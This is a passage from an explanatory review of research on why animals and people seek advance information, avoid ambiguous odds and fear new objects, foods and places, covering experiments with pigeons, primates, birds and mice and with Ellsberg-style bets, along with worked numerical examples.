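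Conditioned reinforcement explains the pigeons' choices better, as long as they pay little attention to how often each signal appears. If a pigeon weighted each signal by its frequency and gave no weight to bad news, the sure-food colour, which appears on only one trial in five, would have to be more than five times as attractive as a colour that means a 50% chance of food. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, it would eventually have to be more than eight times as attractive. If the pigeon mostly ignores frequency, the sure-food colour only has to be the more attractive of the two.

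This explanation predicts that pigeons will have little preference between an option that always gives food and a signalled 50% chance of food. The signalled option leads to the same colour that guarantees food half the time, so a bird that ignored frequency would see little difference between the options. A bird that merely disliked uncertainty would choose the certain option, which also gives twice as much food. In experiments that offered this choice, pigeons did not reliably prefer the certain option.

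This kind of learning may not be enough by itself, though, to make an animal prefer informative signals. Ajuwon and colleagues (2025) tested eight goldfish with two options. Both gave a 50% chance of a food pellet after 5 seconds, but only one showed a coloured circle that revealed the result. Each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days, and the group developed no preference, even though the fish had learned what the circles meant. The test was small, and it did not include the low chances of food at which pigeons show their strongest preference.

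The pleasure of anticipation can explain why people avoid bad news, since learning that nothing is coming spoils the wait. But it needs an extra assumption to explain why people pay for advance news. If enjoyment rose in proportion to the chance of a reward, learning the outcome of a 50% chance early would be no more enjoyable on average than waiting without knowing, because the pleasure gained from good news would equal the pleasure lost to bad news. One proposal is that the surprise of the news intensifies the feelings that follow. In *The value of what's to come*, brain imaging linked this surprise and the pleasure of anticipation to a network that includes the dopamine system.

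*The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* points out that the same brain signals could appear because resolving uncertainty is rewarding or because surprise intensifies anticipation, so brain activity alone does not show which explanation is right. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their monkeys may have liked the big-reward cue more than they disliked the small-reward one. More than one motive may operate at once. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, found evidence that monkeys looked for cues both to reduce uncertainty and to see good signals.

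### A rule that may pay outside the laboratory

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed the foraging explanation to account for why starlings evolved the preference. In the laboratory, a bird that sees the no-food signal must wait for the next trial, but in nature it could leave immediately, so the signal would save it time.

Suppose a bird takes s seconds to find each feeding opportunity and must then wait 10 seconds for any food. At the signalled option, it stays only if the signal predicts food, which happens on 20% of visits. A visit therefore takes s + 2 seconds on average and yields 0.2 portions. A visit to the unsignalled option takes s + 10 seconds and yields 0.5 portions. If s is 1 second, the signalled option gives 4.0 portions a minute and the unsignalled one gives 2.7.

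So the pigeons' preference could make sense where they can leave, but only if they can find food quickly. Once s exceeds about 3.3 seconds, the unsignalled option is better. The gap between trials in the pigeon experiment was 10 seconds, so this calculation predicts the birds' choices only if they mostly ignored the gap. The original model also failed to explain why rats, unlike pigeons and starlings, stop choosing the informative option when it gives them much less food.

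Bari and Gershman tested in people the related idea that early news helps them decide whether to make plans. Suppose a plan is worth 1.5 units if an event happens, making the plan subtracts 0.8, getting the news subtracts 0.1, and putting the matter out of mind is worth 0.25. If the event has a 70% chance, someone who gets the news and plans only if the event will happen can expect 0.7 × (1.5 − 0.8) − 0.1, or 0.39. Planning without the news gives 0.25, the same as not thinking about the event, so it is better to get the news. If the chance is 30%, getting the news gives only 0.11, so it is better not to think about the event.

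Participants were keener to know when the event was more likely, whereas a person who only wanted to reduce uncertainty would value the news equally in both cases. The experiment only partly supports the idea that anxious people seek information because they can't tolerate uncertainty. People with more physical symptoms of anxiety were more willing to pay for information, but those with more negative feelings were less willing.

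The advantages of information may also be too varied for one theory to explain. In *Why do we seek information about the future?*, Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026) compared several theories of how a preference for information could help an animal solve problems in natural environments. Human and animal preferences served goals proposed by several of the theories at once, and combining the theories' estimates of information's value improved performance across different environments.

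### Known odds and harmless cues

A preference for advance information is different from an uncertainty bonus. After hundreds of trials, a pigeon has little left to learn about how often each option gives food. From the signal it learns how the current trial will end, which resolves risk but doesn't help it on the next trial. A player who tries a little-played slot machine, by contrast, learns something that can improve her later choices.

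People who want information they cannot use could even value an option less because it is uncertain. Bennett and colleagues explained their results with a model in which people pay for information because they dislike remaining uncertain. It fitted 37 of the 40 participants in the first experiment better than a model in which only money mattered. But the money-only model gave information no value at all, so the comparison does not show that people paid because they disliked uncertainty. If that was their reason, they might avoid an unfamiliar slot machine, especially if it would take many plays to learn what it pays.

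The information in these experiments was also safe to obtain. Animals gave up food or water and people gave up money, but looking at a cue could not poison them or expose them to a predator. Taking a spore print is the equivalent for the forager with an unknown mushroom. Her willingness to spend an evening on one is little evidence of whether she would eat the mushroom to find out.

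## Ambiguity aversion and when it gives way to exploration

A forager deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar mushroom faces both unknown odds and the danger of poisoning. Experiments on ambiguity aversion usually remove the danger, so people who choose the unknown odds risk only missing a prize or losing a little money.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Each of two urns holds 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black, and the other has red and black in an unknown mix. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if it matches.

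Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this. If a player prefers the known urn when betting on red, her estimate would have to be below 50%. If she also prefers it when betting on black, the same estimate would have to be above 50%. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

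She may suspect that someone has filled the unknown urn to make her lose. But Howard Raiffa pointed out soon afterwards that she can protect herself by tossing a coin to choose her colour. If the share of red balls is q, her chance of winning is then ½q + ½(1 − q), which is 50% for any q. The known urn offers the same odds, so paying extra to use it would be a waste.

### Two formal accounts

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a worst-case rule in 1989. The player considers a range of probabilities, works out the expected value of a bet under each, and values the bet at the lowest result. Suppose the prize is 100 and the chance of winning could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the bet is worth 30 to her, compared with 50 for a bet at known even odds. The rule produces Ellsberg's pattern because it values each bet at its own worst case,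 which is 30% red balls for a bet on red and 30% black balls for a bet on black.

The rule uses only the worst case, so the bet would still be worth 30 to the player if she learned that the chance might be as high as 90% instead of 70%.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a smoother model in 2005 that takes every possible probability into account. The player works out the bet's expected value under each probability. She then transforms these values with a function φ, averages the results, weighting each by how likely she thinks its probability is, and reverses the transformation. She dislikes ambiguity if φ curves downwards, because low values then pull the average down more than high values raise it, and likes ambiguity if φ curves upwards.

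Suppose she thinks the chance of winning is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. The bet's value then depends on φ as follows.

| Rule | Value of the bet |
|---|---|
| Smooth model, φ(x) = x² | 53.9 |
| Smooth model, φ(x) = x | 50.0 |
| Smooth model, φ(x) = √x | 47.9 |
| Smooth model, φ(x) = −1/x | 42.0 |
| Worst-case rule | 30.0 |

Both accounts resemble an uncertainty bonus with a negative b. The two possible values, 30 and 70, have a standard deviation of 20, so the worst-case rule gives the same answer here as b = −1. In the smooth model, the penalty is roughly proportional to the variance. With φ(x) = √x, for example, the penalty is about 2 points here and would be about half a point if the possible chances were 40% and 60%.

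### How people respond to unknown odds

People do not always avoid ambiguity. In their 2015 review of experiments, Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen report that people usually prefer known odds for fairly likely gains but often prefer unknown odds for unlikely ones. The pattern tends to reverse for losses, where many people prefer unknown odds if the loss is fairly likely and known odds if it is unlikely.

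People may seek ambiguity at low probabilities because an unknown chance has more room to be higher than lower. Suppose a player bets on one of ten colours and can draw from either of two urns. One urn has equal numbers of each colour, which gives her a 10% chance of winning, and the other has an unknown mix. If she thinks her colour's share of the unknown urn could be anything from 0% to 30%, the middle of her range is 15%, which is better than the known 10%. The worst-case rule cannot explain why she would choose the unknown urn, because it values that bet at zero.

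The usual aversion to ambiguity may also be weaker than its reputation suggests. Ken Binmore, Lisa Stewart and Alex Voorhoeve examined this in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* (2012) using bets on three colours. Participants knew the chance of drawing red but not how the rest was divided between the other two colours. The experimenters looked for the chance of red at which each person was indifferent between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds.

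Someone who treats the two unknown colours as equally likely should be indifferent between red and either of them when red has a one-in-three chance. Someone who dislikes ambiguity should still prefer red when its chance is somewhat lower. To the researchers' surprise, the assumption of equal likelihood predicted choices much better than the rival theories, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. If ambiguity aversion is this weak, even a modest opportunity to learn could outweigh it.

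### Apes and monkeys

Explanations of ambiguity aversion in people often involve language or fear of embarrassment, but other primates can show a similar aversion. In *Ambiguity Aversion in Rhesus Macaques*, Hayden, Heilbronner and Platt (2010) trained four monkeys to choose between pairs of options. A visual cue for each option showed the chances of getting a large or small amount of juice. The experimenters occasionally obscured one of the cues.

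The monkeys reliably preferred the option whose odds they could see, even when this meant getting less juice. The preference was stronger when the other option was more ambiguous, and people chose in much the same way in a nearly identical task. The monkeys' aversion gradually declined as they learned how often the obscured options gave a reward.

Alexandra Rosati and Brian Hare tested 16 chimpanzees and 14 bonobos in *Chimpanzees and bonobos distinguish between risk and ambiguity*. According to Duke Today (2010), each ape chose between two bowls. One always held peanuts, which the apes liked fairly well. The other held either banana, which they liked more, or cucumber, which they liked less. The experimenter showed the ape two possible contents and then gave it only one, so the ape could see whether its chance of getting banana was 100%, 50% or 0%.

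On some trials, a lid hid the contents of the second bowl. The chance of banana was still 50%, but both species chose the covered bowl less often than an open one with the same odds. They were willing to choose it when the only alternative was cucumber or nothing, so they did not assume it was worthless. According to the blog cogsci.nl, the aversion had disappeared by the second session.

A larger experiment found a bigger difference. Haux, Engelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzee and Human Risk Preferences Show Key Similarities*, offered 55 chimpanzees a choice between two urns. One guaranteed a single peanut, and the other gave two peanuts or none with equal probability. The chimpanzees chose the gamble on 55% of trials when they could see the urn's contents, but on only 25% when the urn was opaque.

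These ape experiments do not fully match Ellsberg's choice. His players avoid the unknown urn whichever colour they bet on, so they can't simply believe that one colour is rare. An ape that avoids a covered bowl or an opaque urn may just underestimate the chance of getting the better food. A test closer to Ellsberg's would offer two opposite bets on the same hidden contents, so that poor odds for one would mean good odds for the other.

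Other primates have gambled readily on partly hidden rewards. Romain, Broihanne and colleagues (2021), in *Non-human primates use combined rules when deciding under ambiguity*, tested 30 capuchins, macaques, orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos. Each animal received a medium-sized cracker, which it could keep or exchange for the contents of a cup that an experimenter had already chosen at random from six. Some cups held a larger cracker and others a smaller one, and on many trials two of the cups were covered.

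No species avoided the gambles with covered cups. When no large cracker was visible, gorillas gambled 19% of the time if some cups were covered and 5% if all were open. This difference may not reflect a taste for ambiguity, because only a covered cup could have held a large cracker. The animals also gambled so often when several large crackers were visible that a mild aversion to ambiguity would have been hard to detect. They had played similar games before and saw each of the 28 arrangements 18 times, so the covered cups may no longer have seemed very ambiguous to them.

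In *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains*, Shahidi, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) let macaques forage more freely. Four males searched a room one at a time for food hidden under a cluster of 21 woodchip piles, in a grid of 81 to 108. Each monkey had five to seven sessions with this arrangement and found between 42% and 100% of the filled piles in a session. After finding food, the monkeys tended to try a nearer pile next, but they did not limit their search to that area.

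Shahidi and colleagues fitted a model in which a pile becomes more attractive if it is close to the monkey, close to food already found, or among many unsearched piles. The last factor represents the value of information, since searching a pile also gives a clue about its neighbours. The weight on information differed between monkeys. Two of them searched for food in a single cluster in some sessions and in four small, scattered groups of piles in others, and their weight on information was higher in the sessions with scattered groups.

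The scattered food was also harder to find. One monkey succeeded in 42% of its searches when the food was in a single cluster, but only 22% when it was in scattered groups. The monkey therefore had fewer finds to search around, which could have led it to search unexplored areas even if its interest in information had not changed.

The experiment shows that macaques, which avoided obscured odds in the juice experiment, will search unknown places freely when that is the only way to eat. It did not test ambiguity aversion, because the monkeys had no alternative with known odds. A pile that a monkey had already searched offered nothing more, so a monkey that avoided unknown piles would have found no food.

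### Why one bet differs from many

Ellsberg's player draws one ball and the game ends, so she cannot use anything she learns about the unknown urn. If she could keep playing, a win from the unknown urn would suggest that it held many balls of her colour, and a loss would be a reason to return to the known urn.

Suppose again that the unknown bet has either a 30% or a 70% chance of paying 100, with each equally likely, and that the known bet has a 50% chance of paying 100. The player tries the unknown bet once. If she wins, she sticks with it for all later choices, and if she loses, she switches to the known bet.

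If the true chance is 30%, the first try yields 30 on average, and each later choice yields 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 50, or 44. If the true chance is 70%, the first try yields 70 on average, and each later choice yields 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50, or 64. Without ambiguity aversion, she can expect 54 per later choice, compared with 50 from the known bet.

The table applies the smooth model to her expected total from this plan.

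| Later choices | Known bet every time | Unknown bet first, φ(x) = √x | Unknown bet first, φ(x) = −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 101.8 | 95.3 |
| 3 | 200 | 209.0 | 200.2 |
| 10 | 550 | 583.8 | 565.6 |

With φ(x) = √x, the player avoids the unknown bet when she has only one choice to make, but tries it if she has at least one later choice. A player with the stronger aversion tries it only if she has at least three later choices. Both players dislike ambiguity as much as before, but the later choices make the information from the bet valuable enough to outweigh that dislike.

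A player who applies the strict worst-case rule to the whole plan never explores in this example. If the true chance is 30%, trying the unknown bet loses 20 points on average, and continuing after a lucky win loses more. Learning helps only if the chance is 70%, and she gives that case no weight. So an ambiguity-averse person can still explore, but only if she gives some weight to cases other than the worst.

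### A game that changes without warning

Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts studied a game with six options, three blue ones with wins and losses of 1 franc and three red ones with wins and losses of 2 francs. The model that best fitted people's choices combined a penalty for options they knew poorly with a bonus for options that had probably just changed. This model also earned the most in simulations.

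On every trial, all three blue options had a 1 in 16 chance of flipping together, so that good ones became bad and bad ones became good. For the red options, the chance was 1 in 4. Players knew that red was less stable, but not how often changes would happen.

The combined model treats uncertainty about an option's payoff and a suspected change in opposite ways. If Q is an option's estimated payoff, E is the uncertainty of that estimate and C is the probability that options of its colour have just changed, the scores are

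option just tried = Q − E − C

other options of the same colour = Q − E + C

Suppose the player has just tried a red option with Q = 0.5 and E = 0.1, and another red option has Q = 0.2 and E = 0.3. If a change is unlikely, with C = 0.05, the option she just tried scores 0.35 and the other scores −0.05, so she will probably stay. If an unexpected loss raises C to 0.6 before the other estimates move, the scores become −0.2 and 0.5. She is then more likely to switch, even though she still knows less about the other option.

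A model with only the bonus for likely changes described 95% of the players better than a model with only the penalty for poor estimates. In 500 simulations of the game, the bonus alone also earned more than the penalty alone, which earned more than a rule that ignored uncertainty. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts suggest that people may avoid ambiguity in Ellsberg's example because they apply a habit that helps them in changing environments to a bet where it has no use.

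Habit in the narrower sense of repeating the last choice may explain the negative bonus that Witte and colleagues found in a different changing game. It is a less likely explanation here, because an earlier analysis of the same choices by Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts still found an aversion to poorly estimated options after allowing for repetition. The bonus for likely changes is harder to interpret, because it also lowers the score of the option just tried. Someone who left an option after a surprising loss would make many of the same choices without working out the probability of a change.

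Michael Frank and colleagues used a game in which players sought out the options they knew least about. The stakes were lower in this game, and the odds stayed the same. Either difference could explain why the two groups behaved in opposite ways.

### When choices involve losses

The available experiments mostly suggest that people explore more when they can lose points or money. If possible losses made them more cautious, they would explore less.

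In a version of the Horizon Task, 34 people played some games to win points and others to avoid losing them. Having more choices left increased their preference for the machine they knew less about, by about the same amount in both kinds of game. They also preferred that machine more in the loss games than in the win games, even when only one choice remained, so this extra preference was not directed exploration.

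The researchers think it came from people's prior expectations, which seemed too pessimistic about gains and too optimistic about losses. These expectations affect people's estimates more when a machine has fewer known payouts. Suppose a player expects a typical machine to pay 40 points. She sees one payout of 60 from machine A and three payouts averaging 60 from machine B. If her expectation counts as much as one payout, she estimates A at 50 and B at 55, so the less known machine looks worse.

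Now suppose the machines produce losses, she expects −40, and both have averaged −60. She estimates the less known machine, A, at −50 and B at −55, so A looks 5 points better. If both had averaged −40, she would have no reason to favour either. In line with this explanation, people were more attracted to the less known machine when losses were larger. The standard theory that people enjoy gambling over losses predicts the opposite, because in that theory the effect of uncertainty shrinks as the amounts grow.

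Losses also make people switch between options more often. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, analysed the choices of 198 people. Each person faced 12 problems and chose 100 times in each between a safe option and a risky one. The payoffs were not described, so people had to learn about them from the results.

Of these people, 63% switched more often in problems with only losses than in problems with only gains, while 35% did the reverse. The difference was largest in the early choices, then shrank, and reversed at the 62nd choice. People who switched more in the loss problems were no more likely to avoid the risky option in problems that mixed gains and losses, so a general aversion to losing does not seem to be the cause.

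A simple rule described the choices best. People tended to repeat a choice if its result was at least as good as the previous result and to switch if it was worse. In the fitted model, the initial chance of switching was 63% after a worse result and 42% otherwise. This rule does not depend on how well people know each option, and following it can lead them from a poorly known option back to a familiar one, so the extra switching is weak evidence for an uncertainty bonus.

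Possible losses also increase search when sampling doesn't affect the payoff. Lejarraga and Hertwig cite an earlier analysis in which people could sample each option freely before making one choice that counted. Participants sampled about 25% more when the options involved losses. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome has to find out what it is, so caution about the final choice can lead to more sampling beforehand. Nature's *How the brain’s amygdala reacts when making decisions to avoid losses* describes another experiment in which people explored unfamiliar options more when avoiding losses than when seeking gains.

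All these losses were small, and players who lost points could try to do better on the next choice. The results therefore provide little evidence about how people explore when a loss could be ruinous.

### What turns the bonus into a penalty

The evidence is much stronger for some of the possible conditions than for others.

| Condition | Effect on the value of a less known option | Strength of evidence |
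|---|---|---|
| More choices remain | Raises it | Strong, since experiments vary the horizon directly |
| Small losses replace gains | Usually raises it, even with one choice left | Moderate, since part of the effect may be simple switching |
| The odds change often | Lowers it, but a suspected change encourages people to try other options | Limited, mainly from one game and its simulations |
| Losses are large | May lower it | Weak, since the comparison also involves differences in stability |
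| People learn the odds from experience instead of a description | May raise it, as aversion fades | Weak in people, somewhat better in other primates |

In Witte and colleagues' version of the Horizon Task, having more choices left to make mostly removed an aversion to ambiguity, so a longer horizon does not guarantee that the information bonus becomes positive. The effect of small losses also depends on how likely they are, since people tend to prefer known odds when a loss is unlikely.

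Description and experience are hard to compare because they usually differ in other ways. Ellsberg's player reads about an urn and bets once, while a player who learns from experience makes many choices and sees the results. The longer horizon alone could make the second player explore more. Experience also removes ambiguity, so the monkeys in the juice experiment may have stopped avoiding the obscured options only because they had learned the odds.

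An experiment could separate the effects of stability and loss size by having the same people play four versions of one game, with odds that are stable or changing and possible losses that are small or large. If large losses produced a penalty on uncertain options even when the odds were stable, that would support Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts' idea that people avoid the unknown because it may be dangerous. If the penalty appeared only when the odds kept changing, the better explanation would be that knowledge has little value when it soon goes out of date.

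## Neophobia: avoidance of new objects, foods and places

Experiments on ambiguity involve small losses, but an animal that approaches something new may be poisoned, trapped or eaten. Neophobia, the avoidance of things because they are new, can protect it from these dangers, but researchers disagree about what counts as new. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, argue that nothing is completely new to an animal, because it compares each new thing with what it has met before and with the dangers it fears from birth. A rat may avoid an unfamiliar food because the food resembles one that made the rat ill. They therefore see neophobia as existing fears spreading to similar things, a process that good experiences can reverse.

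### Measuring a delay

In the standard test, an experimenter puts a new object beside an animal's usual food and times how long the animal takes to feed. The experimenter also times a control trial without the object. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) used this test on 1,439 birds of 136 species and subtracted the control time from the time with the object. A bird that fed after 6 minutes with the object and 1 minute without it would score 5 minutes.

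The control trial is important because an animal can change how quickly it feeds for reasons unrelated to the object. In *Physiological and behavioral responses of house sparrows to repeated stressors*, sparrows fed sooner beside new objects after four days of repeated stress, but they also fed sooner when there was no object, so the faster feeding does not by itself show a loss of neophobia.

Subtracting the control delay does not fully remove the effect of hunger. Suppose a bird's fear of an object starts at 8 units and halves every 10 minutes, and the bird feeds once its fear has fallen to match its hunger. A bird with a hunger of 4 units feeds after 10 minutes, and one with a hunger of 2 units feeds after 20. Both would feed immediately without the object, so the less hungry bird seems twice as neophobic even though both are equally afraid.

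Dorfman and colleagues recommend making sure that animals are equally motivated before comparing their neophobia. As an example, they cite a study that they interpret as finding no neophobia in wild rats, perhaps because the rats wanted the food so much.

In *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, Modlinska and Stryjek (2016) studied a colony of about 50 wild rats on a farm near Warsaw. On 25 days, they put 15 familiar food pellets in one compartment of a box and 15 pellets coated with an unfamiliar spice in the other. The rats took every spiced pellet on 23 of those days. But on the first day of each new flavour, they took the pellets more slowly and more often sniffed the food and left without taking any. By the third day with a flavour, they were as quick as usual.

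Modlinska and Stryjek think the rats had become used to new foods, because their surroundings changed constantly and nobody had poisoned them for at least four years. The researchers did not study a colony in a more stable or more dangerous place, so they could not test this against the explanation based on motivation. The farm also offered crops, compost and dog food, which makes extreme hunger unlikely, although the rats may have competed for food. The rats carried every pellet away from the box, so the cameras could not show how cautiously they ate.

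### Fear and attraction at the same time

Russell Greenberg and Claudia Mettke-Hofmann proposed that neophobia and neophilia, the attraction to new things, are separate processes. In their model, an animal can be both very afraid of a new object and very interested in it. This could happen where new things are often dangerous but also often useful.

Experimenters try to measure interest in a new object separately from fear of it by changing where they put the object. In *Energy Reserves, Information Need and a Pinch of Personality Determine Decision-Making*, blue tits found a small pyramid on a perch in one test and a cotton mop beside their feeder in another. Interest was a bird's only reason to touch the pyramid, but it had to overcome any fear of the mop to eat. Even the pyramid test reflects both motives, because a curious bird may be too frightened to approach.

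Sol, Griffin and colleagues (2011) trapped 60 common mynas in Australian cities and suburbs for *Exploring or Avoiding Novel Food Resources?* The city birds were quicker than the suburban birds to feed beside a hairbrush or a roll of tape, even after allowing for how quickly they fed without either object. They also explored more: when food lay in a wooden well under a lid, they pecked at the well about 2.6 times as often as the suburban birds, after allowing for other differences.

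The researchers then compared several causal models. In the best-fitting model, neophobia slowed the birds in opening the well, partly by making them peck at it less. This counts against the view that fear and exploration are fully independent, but the analysis relied on correlations, so it cannot prove that fear reduced the pecking.

O'Hara, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2017), in *The temporal dependence of exploration on neotic style in birds*, followed exploration for longer. They trained nine species of crows, parrots and their relatives to choose between two pictures on a touchscreen, one of which earned food. In 2 of the 16 trials in each session, a new picture replaced the unrewarded one. Birds that were quick to approach the task chose the new pictures most often in the first quarter of the experiment, and the slowest birds in the last quarter. Fast and slow birds did not differ clearly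 in how often they chose the new pictures overall.

These results may be compatible. The mynas had 20 minutes to open the well, while the birds at the touchscreen had 16 sessions to get used to the task. In a short test, a bird whose fear only delays exploration looks the same as one with no interest in exploring. Neither study directly shows that strong fear and strong interest can coexist in one animal, but the touchscreen results suggest that a cautious animal may still be curious.

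### New objects, new foods and new places

Researchers test responses to new food by comparing how quickly an animal eats familiar and unfamiliar food in a place it knows. They test responses to a new place by timing how long the animal takes to enter. In *Fear of the new?*, Szabo and Ringler (2022) found that tokay geckos hesitated to attack new prey, feed near new objects and enter a new space.

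A species can be hesitant about new objects, foods and places without the same individuals being the most hesitant about each. Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025) tested this with 26 wild-caught house sparrows in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*. An earlier experiment had found no relationship between the birds' responses to new objects and new places, but the new place had contained no food, so the experiment may have measured interest in exploring instead of fear.

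Each sparrow went without food overnight before testing. In the object test, it found its usual dish in its own cage with an unfamiliar object on or around it, such as a paperclip chain or a plastic egg. In the place test, the familiar dish was in the cage next door, and the experimenter opened the divider by about 5 centimetres. Sparrows took longer to feed in both tests than in control trials.

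The correlation between a bird's average feeding delays in the two tests was only 0.33, and with so few birds, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.6. But each bird behaved fairly consistently across repeats of the same test, so the correlation should be about 0.8 if both tests measured a single trait. Fear of new objects and fear of new places may therefore be linked in sparrows, but they do not seem to be the same trait.

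Some sparrows entered the new cage without eating, and Dusang and colleagues could not tell whether these birds were exploring or trying to escape. Dusang and colleagues did not test new foods, but there is some evidence about those from mynas. City mynas were less afraid of new objects than suburban ones, but the two groups did not differ clearly in how soon they ate a new food, rice dyed blue or green.

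New objects, foods and places involve different dangers, so it makes sense for an animal to treat them differently. According to *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet*, rats first avoid a new food, then sample it gradually, and eat more if they do not become ill. They learn to avoid a food even when the illness begins up to six hours after eating it. A small taste limits the dose of a poison, but even a brief visit to a new place may give a predator enough time to attack.

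### Past danger and the price of caution

Grant Brown, Maud Ferrari, Douglas Chivers and their colleagues have studied how danger affects neophobia in fish and amphibians. They typically spend several days adding chemicals from the injured skin of the same species to the animals' water. These chemicals signal that a predator is attacking nearby. The researchers then introduce an unfamiliar smell. Animals that were exposed to the chemicals tend to respond to this smell as if it came from a predator, while those from safer conditions respond much less.

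Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in zebrafish (*Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*). The response may help animals survive. Dorfman and colleagues cite an experiment in which young reef fish exposed to signs of predators in captivity survived better after release into the wild.

Dorfman and colleagues also predict that a temporary rise in danger will not change neophobia if it does not change an animal's fears, experience or motivation. A small nocturnal animal should then be no more afraid of a new object under a full moon than on a dark night, even if predators can see the animal more easily in moonlight.

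Differences between species also fit the idea that danger encourages neophobia, though less directly. In the study by Miller and colleagues, a new object delayed feeding by about 136 seconds more in migratory species than in non-migratory ones. Migrants pass through many places without time to learn what is dangerous there. The delay also fell by about 62 seconds for each additional type of food in a species' diet. Birds that eat many foods may gain more from investigating new things, or low neophobia may have allowed them to broaden their diets.

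However, *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic* notes that neophobia delays contact with new food and can slow learning and problem-solving. Szabo and Ringler argue that animals usually err on the side of caution because missing a real threat can be fatal, while avoiding something harmless only wastes an opportunity.

Whether avoidance is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts. Suppose an animal that approaches a deadly object loses the 500 meals it would otherwise have eaten in its life. If avoiding a harmless object means missing one meal, avoidance is worthwhile when more than about one new object in 500 is deadly. If the animal misses 100 meals by staying away from a good feeder, avoidance is worthwhile only when more than one in six is deadly.

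### Mice that kept their tails behind them

An experiment with mice shows how avoidance of a harmless object can become lasting. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues gave 26 mice two days to get used to a large open arena. They then put a new object in it and filmed the mice over four more days, using software to track each animal's nose, ears and tail base.

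In the first 10 minutes with the object, every mouse approached it nose first, with its tail behind, and then retreated. Over time, some mice began to expose their tails to the object, but others never did. The researchers took tail exposure as a sign that a mouse was engaging with the object freely. Some mice also spent less time in that part of the arena than they had when it was empty, so they were avoiding the object rather than just uninterested in it. Mice that stayed away on the first day tended to stay away on later days too.

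To separate unfamiliarity from surprise, the researchers gave nine other mice time with the object before it appeared in the arena and compared them with nine mice that had never seen it. Both groups first approached with their tails behind, but the mice that knew the object soon exposed their tails and spent more time near it. An unexpected object thus made mice cautious at first even if they knew it, and unfamiliarity made them slower to engage with it.

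The researchers then looked at dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a brain region involved in learning and choice. The dopamine cells that supply this area respond to intense or new stimuli but not to rewards. The researchers used a toxin to destroy this supply in 17 mice and gave 17 others a harmless injection. Both groups still began by approaching the object with their tails behind them, but the mice without the dopamine supply spent more time near it and exposed their tails more often. These mice also made fewer cautious approaches and retreats in a finer analysis of movement.

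In 15 more mice, a sensor showed that dopamine rose in this area when a mouse was closest to the object and about to retreat. Mice with larger rises spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails.

Akiti and colleagues explain these results with a learning model in which a mouse starts with an estimate of how threatening the object is. This estimate is higher for more physically striking objects and varies between mice. As the mouse visits the object and nothing bad happens, its estimate of the threat at the object falls. Meanwhile, it learns to associate the area nearby with the object, so the threat it expects in that area rises before it falls.

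A simplified version shows how this can trap a mouse. Suppose each visit reduces the mouse's threat estimate for the object by 20% and moves its estimate for the nearby area 20% of the way to the object's estimate at the start of that visit. The mouse stops visiting if its estimate for the nearby area exceeds 3.

| Visits completed | Threat expected nearby, if the initial guess is 5 | Threat expected nearby, if the initial guess is 10 |
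|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The mouse with the lower guess keeps visiting and learns that the object is harmless. The other mouse stops after two visits, so it never reaches the later values in its column. It would have lost its fear if it had kept visiting.

The full model also includes the mouse's uncertainty about the threat. A mouse that expects little threat but is unsure keeps its tail behind it until further visits make it more certain.

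Akiti and colleagues suggest that brains start with a guess about threat because an animal that waited for direct evidence of danger might be killed or seriously injured before it could learn from it. But their results do not establish this model, and they describe another that fits similar behaviour, in which dopamine encourages investigation up to a point and too much causes avoidance. A later Bayesian model of the same mice uses prior beliefs about danger and differences in sensitivity to the worst outcomes.

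### Is neophobia a form of ambiguity aversion?

Neophobia and ambiguity aversion both bias choices toward the known option, and both can fade with experience. Monkeys became more willing to choose options with obscured odds as they learned how often those options gave a reward. Mice in *Pharmacological sensitivity of reflexive and nonreflexive outcomes* ate almost no white chocolate when they first encountered it, but started eating sooner and ate more over the next two trials.

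Neophobia and ambiguity aversion may have different causes, though. Ellsberg's player has no reason to think the unknown urn is worse than the known one, but a neophobic animal may expect a new object to be dangerous. In the model by Akiti and colleagues, mice that estimate a high threat keep avoiding the object, while mice that estimate a low threat but are uncertain about it approach cautiously. If the model is right, the mice that stayed away were pessimistic about the object, which is different from disliking unknown odds.

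The best evidence that uncertainty itself affects neophobia comes from fish. Demers, Chivers and colleagues (2020) found that unpredictable danger made neophobia stronger, in *Unpredictable risk enhances induced neophobia in northern red-bellied dace*. Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023) suggest that guppies rely on neophobia when they lack information about local dangers, in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*. But a fish that cannot tell when a predator is coming may also expect more danger at any given moment, so pessimism could explain these results too.

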